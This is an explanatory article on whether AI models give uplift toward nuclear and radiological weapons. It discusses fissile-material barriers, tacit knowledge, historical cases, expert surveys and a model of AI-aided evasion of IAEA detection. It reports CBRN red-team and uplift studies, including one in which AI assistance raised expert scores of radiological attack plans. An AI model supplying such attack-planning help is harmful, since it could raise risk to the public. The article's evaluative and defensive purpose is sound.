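# Does AI make nuclear and radiological weapons easier to develop?

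## What AI help would mean for a nuclear bomb and for a dirty bomb

A nuclear weapon releases the energy of a nuclear chain reaction and can destroy a city. A radiological weapon, commonly called a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no armed group is publicly known to have built one. Governments have kept the number of nuclear-armed states low through treaties, export controls and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

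Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, some experts have worried that AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, could give a state or an armed group weapons help it couldn't get otherwise. The large AI companies now list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in their risk policies, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tested its models on radiological and nuclear questions. Sceptics answer that a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that no chatbot can supply either. They disagree partly because "help" can mean several different things, and partly because the debate conflates nuclear bombs with dirty bombs, which pose very different problems for anyone trying to acquire one.

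### Help compared with what?

This help is usually called uplift, meaning the added chance, speed or quality of success that AI gives someone compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that explains nuclear fission to a student gives no uplift if the school library has a physics textbook. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study that Amazon ran with outside weapons specialists, counts only the improvement over web search, open literature and community forums. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline. For a government, the comparison must also include the physicists and engineers it can hire, so a model that performs like a competent consultant changes little for a ministry that already employs fifty of them.

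Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure:

U = (performance with AI) ÷ (performance without AI)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people did five times as well with AI. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group working without the model, and many safety tests have none. In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do harm, and the exercise often ends once the model has produced something dangerous. This shows what the model can output, but not how much it would help a malicious user, because nobody has checked what the same user could have found in an afternoon of searching.

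It also matters who receives the help. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, uses "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for help to states and groups that are already capable. The broader definition above covers both, but the distinction is worth keeping because the two call for different tests. Gupta and colleagues excluded trained specialists from their study, reasoning that specialists can already plan an attack and would blur the measurement. That makes sense if the question is whether a model creates new threats, but it leaves out people with real training who are stuck on one problem outside their own field. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about biological weapons, argues that help to such people matters more than help to novices, but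 acknowledges that it is harder to measure because experts differ so much. Help to trained people matters even more for nuclear weapons, because the most likely builders of a bomb are states with trained staff.

### Five stages and a scarce material

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages. Research and development produces the scientific understanding and the designs. Acquisition means obtaining the source materials, equipment and facilities. Production takes the work from pilot scale to the quantities a weapon requires. Weaponisation turns the product into a usable weapon through fabrication, assembly and testing. Delivery brings the weapon to its target.

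For a nuclear weapon, the main difficulties are in acquisition and production, because a bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. This is mainly highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium is common in the Earth's crust, but only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that weapons need. Enrichment raises that share, modestly for most reactor fuel and much further for a bomb. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors, and a specialised plant then has to separate it from the used fuel. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report, calls acquiring enough fissile material the most significant technological barrier to a bomb.

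Producing fissile material is also the part of a nuclear weapons programme that outsiders can most easily detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment and plutonium separation need large installations or give off detectable traces, whereas final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. The IAEA's safeguards (inspections, measurements and records) track declared stocks, and national intelligence services look for undeclared plants. Theft is an unreliable way to obtain the material. Gupta and colleagues cite a University of Maryland dataset of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and in 19 of them the material later returned to official hands. The dataset would not include thefts that nobody noticed.

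Another barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions don't fully convey, such as a machinist's feel for when a cut is going wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the observation that the main barrier for untrained people in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. Nuclear work also requires this kind of skill. Allison and Herzog think AI may lower the barrier by guiding less experienced staff through unfamiliar work, and some of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed shared that worry. Bajema and Zarka doubt that a model can replace hands-on experience, and most of the experts in their survey saw AI as a way to speed up the work of people who already have skills and resources.

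A nuclear programme has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. AI help with the other stages therefore adds little to a group's overall chance if the group is unlikely to get fissile material, and much more if it already has the material. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 100 chance of getting fissile material and, once it has the material, a 1 in 4 chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance is 1 in 400. An AI model that doubled the second figure would raise the overall chance to 1 in 200. That is an uplift of 2 by Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, but a gain of only a quarter of one percentage point. If the group already had the material, the same doubling would add 25 points.

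### Where a dirty bomb differs

The clearest difference between the two weapons is access to material. Hospitals, factories, farms and research institutes all use radioactive sources, whereas no government would allow plutonium to be so widespread. Some sources remain after the machines that used them are retired or the clinics close. In August 2026 the United States removed one from a disused cancer-treatment device in Guatemala because officials feared that thieves might steal it to make a dirty bomb, as Fox News reported in *US removes radioactive cancer-treatment material from Central American country over 'dirty bomb' risk* (2026). These sources are regulated and can kill the people who handle them, but obtaining them doesn't require building an enrichment plant.

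A radiological weapon also takes less expertise to build. It needs no chain reaction, so it avoids most of the physics and precision engineering that make a nuclear explosive so hard to build. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) considers terrorists more likely to try to assemble their own device, either a crude nuclear one or a radiological one, than to get hold of a finished nuclear weapon.

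A nuclear bomb would do far more harm than a dirty bomb. A nuclear explosion kills people across a city through blast, heat and radiation. The best-documented example of what dispersed radioactivity does to a city is a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, which the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reconstructs. A radiotherapy clinic had moved out of its premises and left a treatment machine behind. Two people who did not know what it was took part of it for scrap, and the radioactive source broke open. Friends and relatives handled the contents for days before anyone connected the material with the illnesses that followed.

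Four people died. Doctors identified 20 people who needed hospital treatment, and the IAEA's summary of its report lists 28 with radiation burns. The disruption affected far more people. Health workers monitored some 112,000 and found contamination on or in 249 of them. The authorities evacuated 200 residents and demolished seven houses, and the clean-up left 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. Much of the harm came from fear and the response to it. The IAEA attributes the volume of waste to very strict clean-up limits, which officials had set under heavy political and public pressure.

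Goiânia is an imperfect guide to an attack. The victims were in close contact with the material for days without knowing it was dangerous, which would be less likely after an attack that people had noticed. But the exposure in Goiânia was accidental, and someone trying to hurt people might do more harm.

Different actors have also pursued the two kinds of weapon. Governments ran the nuclear programmes that have tested the inspection system, including Iraq's clandestine programme, which inspectors largely missed until 1991. Radiological plots come mostly from armed groups and individuals, and few get far. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a canister of radioactive material in a Moscow park without dispersing it. PBS, the US public broadcaster, takes the episode as a sign that terrorists were willing to use such material. Gupta and colleagues draw on a database of plots by non-state actors to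 set the rates below.

| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release | Plots that led to use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 55% |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 26% |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 7% |

None of the radiological cases caused 100 or more casualties, and the worst caused 50. With only three completed cases, one more or one fewer would change the percentage considerably. It also depends on what the compilers count, and they left out vague early schemes and cases in which someone held a weapon only to make threats. Researchers keep revising the underlying records. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, describes updates to several such databases and the merger of two. Still, radiological plots have been rarer than chemical or biological ones, and a smaller share of them has ended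 in use.

### If the material is easier to get, what is left for AI to add?

Radioactive material for a dirty bomb is much easier to get than fissile material, whose scarcity makes advice nearly worthless to a would-be nuclear terrorist. By the multiplication above, any improvement in the other steps therefore matters more for a dirty bomb, and AI could help more. But if a dirty bomb takes only modest expertise, a model has little missing knowledge to supply. The people who spread contamination through Goiânia, for example, had no knowledge of radiation.

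The usual reply is that a plot needs more than knowledge of radiation, because someone has to organise it, notice its weak points and carry it through. Most of the 42 recorded plots failed at one of these steps. Language models offer general competence at planning, and there is now some evidence on whether that helps. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants with little or no specialist training write attack plans on paper, about 120 of them in the radiological part of the study. Some had only the internet. Others also had an AI model that Amazon had not yet released, either from the start or to revise a plan they had already written. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as confirmed uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

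Only the radiological plans passed. The nuclear exercise was about smuggling fissile material rather than designing a weapon, so its result is not direct evidence about whether AI helps anyone build a bomb.

This result is some evidence against the view that AI has little to add to a radiological plot. A plausible explanation is that experts give a better-written plan more credit when no single obstacle would make it fail anyway. But Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological plans as only slightly above the threshold. The two groups are also not strictly comparable, because participants in the radiological group had to have taken at least one relevant college course, while the nuclear group had no such minimum. And nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about documents and don't test whether a plotter could get past a locked door or a police informant.

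In the same study, experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted radiological plan would end in use of the weapon at 23 per cent, far above the 7 per cent in the historical record. The study counted this as a second warning sign, but the gap does not measure uplift, because the historical figure comes from real plots, where police intervened and plotters made mistakes, while the experts were judging plans on paper. Amazon changed the model before release, and in repeat tests it no longer crossed the thresholds.

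The counterargument is that a dirty bomb would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion. Eisenstadt and Mukhlis, analysts at the Washington Institute, expect dirty bombs to cause few casualties but heavy costs and great fear, which fits both Goiânia and the record of plots. The radiological exercise, by contrast, set participants a goal of harming at least 100 people, which no recorded plot has done. So even if AI makes a radiological attack somewhat more likely, the added risk is mainly of contamination, evacuation and expense, though that may be all an attacker seeking publicity wants. A nuclear explosion would do so much harm that even a slight increase in its likelihood would matter, provided that AI can help at all with the material and the engineering.

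## Is knowledge or material the main barrier?

People who doubt that AI matters much for nuclear weapons usually reason along these lines:

1. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material.
2. AI cannot produce fissile material.
3. The basic science of the bomb has been public for decades.
4. AI therefore adds little to anyone's chance of getting a bomb.

Nobody in the debate disputes that a bomb needs fissile material. Allison and Herzog worry about AI more than most nuclear specialists do, yet they accept that material and production capacity would constrain a weapons programme even if it had "superintelligent design aids", so they cap AI's effect in their model of concealment and detection. The other steps in the argument are less certain. Building a bomb may take knowledge that isn't in published science. AI might help people make plutonium, even though it cannot make plutonium itself. Whether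 a gain counts as "little" also depends on how one measures it.

### Three physicists and the open literature

People who argue that the science is public usually cite the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state would get the bomb next. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could do if they were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had access only to unclassified technology.

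The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified US records, has published the papers the government has released. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing and technical support, but not secret information. The organisers worried that even a colleague's raised eyebrow might give something away, so the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three.

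The design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but nobody built the device. The physicists learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. By Dobson's account, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This supports the sceptics, because if newcomers could produce a credible design from 1960s publications, a government with good physicists would save a few person-years at most by having a model explain the same literature. The experiment is less informative about groups without such people. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Livermore looked for proven ability in independent research when it hired at that level. A terrorist group might fail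 to recruit even one person like that, and a capable model might partly make up for the missing expertise.

Outsiders also can't fully check the result. The US government has withheld most of the design, the reading list and the conclusions about whether the device was practicable. The public evidence of success is a statement by Frank, a State Department notice and interviews journalists conducted decades later.

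The physicists' bomb existed only on paper. *Weekly document 8 reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, objects to headlines that suggest otherwise, and treats the design as minor compared with producing the material and making and assembling the parts. The experiment's cost estimates support this view. In the appendix on costs, C. R. Henry named the production of fissile material as the major expense, at about $60 million to build the facilities and $10 million a year to run them, in 1960s prices. Running them would take several hundred people, compared with three for the design.

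### Skills that documents leave out

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article about MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, presents their argument that published knowledge is not enough to build a bomb. They argue that weapons work depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if experienced designers died without training successors. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy in documents or computer files. Language models learn largely from such files, so they are less likely to have tacit knowledge than explicit knowledge.

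Their evidence is historical. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, first expected that turning fissile material into a weapon would be easy. The Los Alamos laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists who tried to copy it still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain's copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although British scientists had worked on the original.

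The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Programmes that already had both the material and the documents are a better test, and Dennis describes two in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, and its first two weapons tests failed. However, its designers had chosen to try unfamiliar approaches, which would have raised the risk of failure for anyone. Citing press reports, Dennis also says that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this hardly sped up Pakistan's own weapon. If those reports are right, a state can have the material and the instructions and still face years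 of work.

It is less clear how many years a lack of tacit knowledge adds. Dennis calls it a "show slower", meaning that it makes a programme fail more often and cost more but doesn't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they think South Africa's programme did something similar. Missing skill is therefore a bigger obstacle to a reliable arsenal than to a single crude bomb, which is all a terrorist would want.

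Skills can also stop being tacit. Dennis gives the example of a common laboratory method for copying DNA, which once worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine that any laboratory can buy. AI might do something similar for nuclear work, as Allison and Herzog expect, but the DNA method became routine because there was a large commercial market for the machine, and bomb-making has no such market. Allison and Herzog reply that AI doesn't need one, because companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science for paying customers, and some of that competence carries over to weapons work even if no one intends it.

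### Libya had the documents

Libya received nuclear weapon design information but built no weapon, and the case is well documented. The information came from the clandestine network of A. Q. Khan, who had helped to develop Pakistan's enrichment programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which reviews two decades of Libyan nuclear activity, dates the delivery of documents on weapon design and manufacture to late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said it never worked on them. Inspectors found no sign of weapons development and concluded that the country lacked the capability to design or make the components.

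Libya also had no fissile material, so its case doesn't prove that a design is useless without skilled people. It had started work on enrichment in the early 1980s, and a foreign expert spent about a decade there without producing a working centrifuge, the machine that most enrichment plants use. Later it ordered 10,000 centrifuges through the Khan network and received large shipments of parts, but not all the parts needed for complete machines. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, about two years after the design documents had arrived, and even with excellent weapon designers it would not have had a bomb by then.

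Libya had money, a willing supplier and about twenty years, but it never enriched any uranium. In 1984, a Libyan official turned down an offer from Khan because the scientific and industrial demands seemed too great. Libya had the raw material, having imported more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate, but it lacked an industry that could process it.

This makes it harder to separate knowledge from material as barriers. A thief has to get past the security around fissile material, but a government that lacks material mostly lacks working plants, which require skilled people as well as equipment. The IAEA also noted that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to copy and spread. Some secret knowledge had therefore escaped government control long before chatbots existed.

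### What nuclear specialists expect

None of these cases involved AI. Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting expert opinion on what difference it might make. Their study is dated September 2025 and was published in January 2026. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, and then sent out a survey of about 150 questions, with both rating scales and space for written answers. Finally, they held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry worked through scenarios for the next few years. Most of the core nuclear questions in the survey received between 20 and 42 answers.

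Respondents to the survey, which also covered biological and chemical weapons, broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". On nuclear weapons, most thought it could help with simulation and design work where good data exist. They expected modest gains in making non-nuclear parts and were more doubtful about the most sensitive components. The main reason for this caution is that specialised AI tools need large amounts of relevant data, most of which governments keep secret, so the programmes with the best data need the least help. Several interviewees added that anyone who has to ask an AI basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. This is a fair point about a novice working alone, but it applies less to a government whose chemists are competent but whose engineers have never built anything like this.

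Bajema and Zarka say that states with expertise and resources stand to benefit most from AI. They also say that AI may matter more to countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. These claims are compatible if the biggest gains go to states that have trained staff and some industry but no arsenal.

The survey's sample was small and came mostly from the United States and allied countries. The published summary uses phrases such as "most respondents" instead of percentages, so the size of the dissenting minority is unknown. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured experts who advise or support governments. These experts know the obstacles to building a bomb well, but nobody has a track record of forecasting how AI will affect those obstacles. Bajema and Zarka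 warn that specialists in a slow-moving field may become complacent about a fast-moving one. More than a year of new models has also come out since the experts answered. Bajema and Zarka accept that their conclusions could change if AI learned to do hands-on work through robots or began to advance science by itself. Allison and Herzog thought in 2025 that models were already producing original proofs and algorithms.

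### AI and the supply of material

AI cannot itself produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, as Bajema and Zarka point out, but it might help a plant do so. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that it can. The article looks at how other industries use AI to spot faults before machines break down, to tune processes and designs, and to discover new methods. According to the article, the first two uses could carry over to nuclear material production and raise output, cut costs and improve safety. Discovery might eventually change the whole process, but in 2023 the article found few applications in nuclear science that were ready for use.

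He and Degtyarev's argument requires data from the machines in question, which terrorist groups and states starting from nothing don't have. It therefore applies mainly to governments that already run nuclear plants, where AI might make production cheaper or more reliable. It also rests on an analogy with civilian industry, not on a measured gain in weapons material. Still, it shows that AI's inability to produce fissile material is not enough reason to dismiss the help it could give states. He and Degtyarev think algorithms are too widely available to control, and propose that governments instead restrict transfers of sensitive data and advanced computing equipment.

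A group without a plant to make nuclear material would have to steal it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, an update from an AI industry body, calls access to high-quality nuclear material the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. It draws on workshops in 2025, where nuclear security experts said the gravest outcomes were the theft of enough material for a possible nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility. The sceptics' argument about material doesn't cover sabotage, because it doesn't require building a bomb.

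The Forum expects AI to accelerate existing threats more than create new ones, mainly by helping people gather scattered public information and plan. Nuclear sites have several independent layers of protection, so someone with a better plan would still have to get past them to reach the material. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening those protections may do more good than focusing on what models can do.

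This conclusion suits AI companies, since it gives much of the work to nuclear operators. The workshops also excluded weapon design from the start, because assessing it would have required classified information, so they could not have ranked design knowledge as the main problem. The Forum's update is also not fully independent of Bajema and Zarka's study, because the same Vienna centre helped run the workshops. But the historical cases also suggest that obtaining material is the harder part. If so, even a little help with theft could matter more than a lot of help with physics.

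### Replacing experts, or speeding up the ones a state has

Allison and Herzog worry mainly that AI may soon replace some of the scarce specialists a weapons programme needs. Governments once deterred by the difficulty of the work might then see a bomb as feasible. Allison and Herzog also cite Montgomery, who argued in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with complex hardware in the past. They reply that commercial AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison supports their point about adoption, but the hobbyists already had working drones, while a government that uses AI well would still have to build the plants a weapons programme needs.

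Evidence is firmer that AI can speed up weapons work in a state that already has everything else it needs. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. Aircraft dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful flight tests that May. The agency said the work was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

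Those gains are large, but the agency did not separate AI's contribution from that of the printers and computers, and it presented the vehicle as a proof of concept, not a weapon. The project involved three national laboratories, a production plant and two of the agency's flagship supercomputers. A newcomer could rent a similar AI model but not those facilities or supercomputers. Aires Tide fits the survey's picture of AI as an accelerator. It concerns engineering, which an established nuclear power can improve without producing more fissile material.

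### How small is a small gain?

In the earlier calculation, the chance of getting material stayed fixed, but AI might raise that chance too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group has a 0.5 chance of solving the knowledge problem and a 0.001 chance of getting the material. Its chance of success is then 0.0005.

| What AI improves | Knowledge | Material | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
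| Knowledge only | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Material only | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |

If AI raises the knowledge figure to 0.9, the chance of success rises to 0.0009, a relative gain of 80 per cent and an absolute gain of 4 in 10,000. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.001. Doubling the chance of getting material would have the same effect, though in absolute terms that chance would change much less than the knowledge figure. If AI both raised the knowledge figure to 0.9 and doubled the chance of getting material, success would be 3.6 times as likely as before.

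Even this tiny absolute gain may be worth preventing. If a bomb killed 100,000 people, a 0.0004 increase in the probability of success would mean 40 more expected deaths for every group that tried. The calculation also assumes that the number of groups trying is fixed, but a group that believes it could finish a bomb has more reason to seek the material. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees doubt that many groups would try, because most violent groups stick to methods they know, and conventional weapons are much easier to get and use.

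For a government with its own enrichment plant, the chance of getting material might be 0.5. The same improvement in knowledge, from 0.5 to 0.9, would then raise the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.45, a gain of 20 percentage points. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that a country with good physicists would start above 0.5 on design. If it started at 0.9, perfect knowledge would add only five points. The largest gains would go to a state with fissile material within reach and weak engineering, and few states have both. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know how to do every step of nuclear fuel production and have not built weapons. Their reasons are mostly political and include the risk of getting caught.

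## Does AI help hide a weapons programme or help find one?

A government building a nuclear bomb in secret has to avoid detection by IAEA inspectors and other countries' intelligence services. If AI made secret plants smaller or purchases abroad less conspicuous, it could help the government do that. AI could also help the inspectors, who collect more camera footage, trade records and satellite images than they have time to study.

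### How inspectors follow the material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is. Plant operators keep accounts of this material. The opening stock, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the stock that inspectors find. A small gap may be measurement error, but a large one could mean that someone has taken material.

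Inspectors compare the accounts with operating records and take their own measurements and samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors want an unbroken record, which they call continuity of knowledge. If they lose access for a while, a later visit may not reveal what happened in the gap, as The Conversation explains.

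These tools work best at sites that a state has declared. Iraq's secret programme relied on undeclared sites and foreign procurement, and its discovery in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol. This agreement gives the IAEA more information and access to more places in states that accept it. Without the Protocol, the IAEA can say that a state's declared material has stayed in peaceful use, but it can't give credible assurance that the state is hiding nothing. Even with the Protocol, reaching that broader conclusion takes time. In 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that the IAEA had reached it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

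Inspectors concentrate on the production of fissile material, the most visible part of a weapons programme, which limits how much AI can help a state hide one. A model that speeds up design calculations is speeding up work that inspectors were unlikely to see anyway. To make a programme much harder to find, AI would have to make production or procurement less visible.

### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog expect AI to do that, partly by helping states make parts for themselves that they would otherwise have to buy abroad. They built a mathematical model of the contest, whose central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index:

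RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a would-be nuclear state's ability to evade detection, D is the world's ability to detect, and t is the number of years since 2025. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which means the detectors are well ahead.

The two abilities grow differently. Evasion follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off below a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits such as the amount of material a plant can process:

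P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI and other technologies improve. Detection rises in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7, because governments have tended to improve it after a crisis, as they did after Iraq.

A second formula turns the index into the chance of detecting a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance is about 98 per cent if the detectors lead by 10 points, 55 per cent if the two sides are level and 12 per cent if the evader leads by 10. It never drops below 10 per cent, because any secret can leak. The model also assumes that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. Allison and Herzog get this figure by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one each year.

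In the mildest scenario, "Limited AI", language models level off at roughly the standard of a capable graduate student, and g is 0.23, so evasion would double every three years if it had no ceiling. Evasion reaches 34 in year 3, when detection rises to 55, and overtakes detection early in year 7. The second upgrade then raises detection to 59, about one point below evasion. By year 10 evasion is at 80 and the chance of catching a programme has fallen to the 10 per cent minimum. Over the decade, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17, which means a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

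Allison and Herzog then vary three things. Evasion can grow faster. Governments can fund a "moonshot", three larger detection upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6 that together raise D to 82 and make the detectors better at distinguishing real signals from false ones. States can also become more willing to attempt a weapons programme when they see that evasion is well ahead of detection, which raises the rate of attempts to as much as four times its starting level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

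| Scenario | Initial doubling time of evasion | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, states more willing | Moonshot, states more willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the slowest scenario, the moonshot removes nearly all the risk. In the fastest, evasion overtakes detection in the second year with or without the moonshot, so it barely matters unless states respond to the balance between the two. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early, but that if AI improves very fast, they would gain more from export controls, limits on the spread of AI models and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

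### How much depends on the assumptions

Allison and Herzog present the model as a heuristic, not a forecast. The starting values of 20 and 50 reflect a widely held view that detectors are ahead today. Nobody has measured either number, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to anything an inspector could count.

The growth rates largely decide the outcome. Even under "Limited AI", evasion quadruples in ten years while detection improves by 18 per cent, so it is unsurprising that evasion wins. If detection improved by 5 per cent a year, it would still be ahead in year 10 of that scenario. To keep up with "Transformative AI", it would have to improve by about 30 per cent a year at first, which is hard to imagine for an international agency. The pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on how fast detection improves if AI helps evaders slowly, but much less if it helps them very fast.

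However, AI progress probably doesn't translate so directly into hiding a weapons programme. The seven-month doubling time is based on how fast AI models have improved at some tasks, and a model that is twice as good at those tasks doesn't halve the size of an enrichment plant. The ceiling of 120 is meant to allow for such limits, but it still lets evasion grow to six times its present level.

The moonshot looks better than it should because the calculation stops at ten years. In the "Limited AI" case, detection is then at 82 and evasion at 80, and evasion overtakes detection about four months later. A year after the cut-off, the chance of catching a programme would have fallen to about 18 per cent. Allison and Herzog treat the detectors' lead in this case as permanent, but under their own equations it would last only if governments kept upgrading detection.

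Another of their results doesn't follow from the equations. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when AI improves fastest, but the formula gives a cut of about 6 per cent. The rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog check it against the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found.

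The model also leaves out some political effects. Allison and Herzog note that a sudden improvement in detection could make a state with a secret programme pause or give up, but could also make it race openly for a bomb before anyone stops it.

### Detection gains from commercial AI too

The argument for the gap between the two growth rates is that commercial demand drives the AI that would-be nuclear states can use, while detection equipment is custom-built and underfunded. Promising detection software can also go unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and reliability. But detection efforts can use commercial AI too, and some already do.

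The best published performance figure is for a tool that helps inspectors review surveillance footage from European nuclear plants. Inspectors used to check long stretches of footage in which nothing relevant happened. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the tool can cut the events needing manual review at an installation from 700 to 11 over six months. Inspectors in the European Union are now rolling it out.

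The tool shows how a small, specialised field can build on technology from a large commercial one. Nobody sells a model that recognises the equipment in a particular nuclear plant, and the objects and activities of interest vary from one plant to the next. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a pretrained general vision model. For each camera and area of interest, they add a small classifier, which an inspector trains by labelling examples as relevant or not. The software selects examples worth labelling and extends the labels to similar images, which reduces the inspector's work. Another image-review system, *FATCAT*, uses models that handle both images and text, again with a person checking the results.

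The 98 per cent figure measures saved labour, not how often the tool misses something. The Joint Research Centre says that, after lengthy testing with inspectors, the tool still catches everything that matters. Even a perfect version would only cover places where the IAEA has cameras, which would not include a secret plant. It can help the search for secret plants only by freeing up staff time.

Trade records offer a more direct way to look for undeclared activity, because a secret programme may still need to buy things abroad. In a two-year project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the research group C4ADS applied machine learning to more than four million records and found 50 new leads. C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) also reports that automated data preparation helped find twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. Those results are old by the standards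 of AI, and a lead is only a reason to investigate. This kind of search is also difficult because illicit records are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that four of the four million records are illicit and a model wrongly flags only one innocent record in a thousand. Analysts would have to sort through about 4,000 false alarms to find the four real cases.

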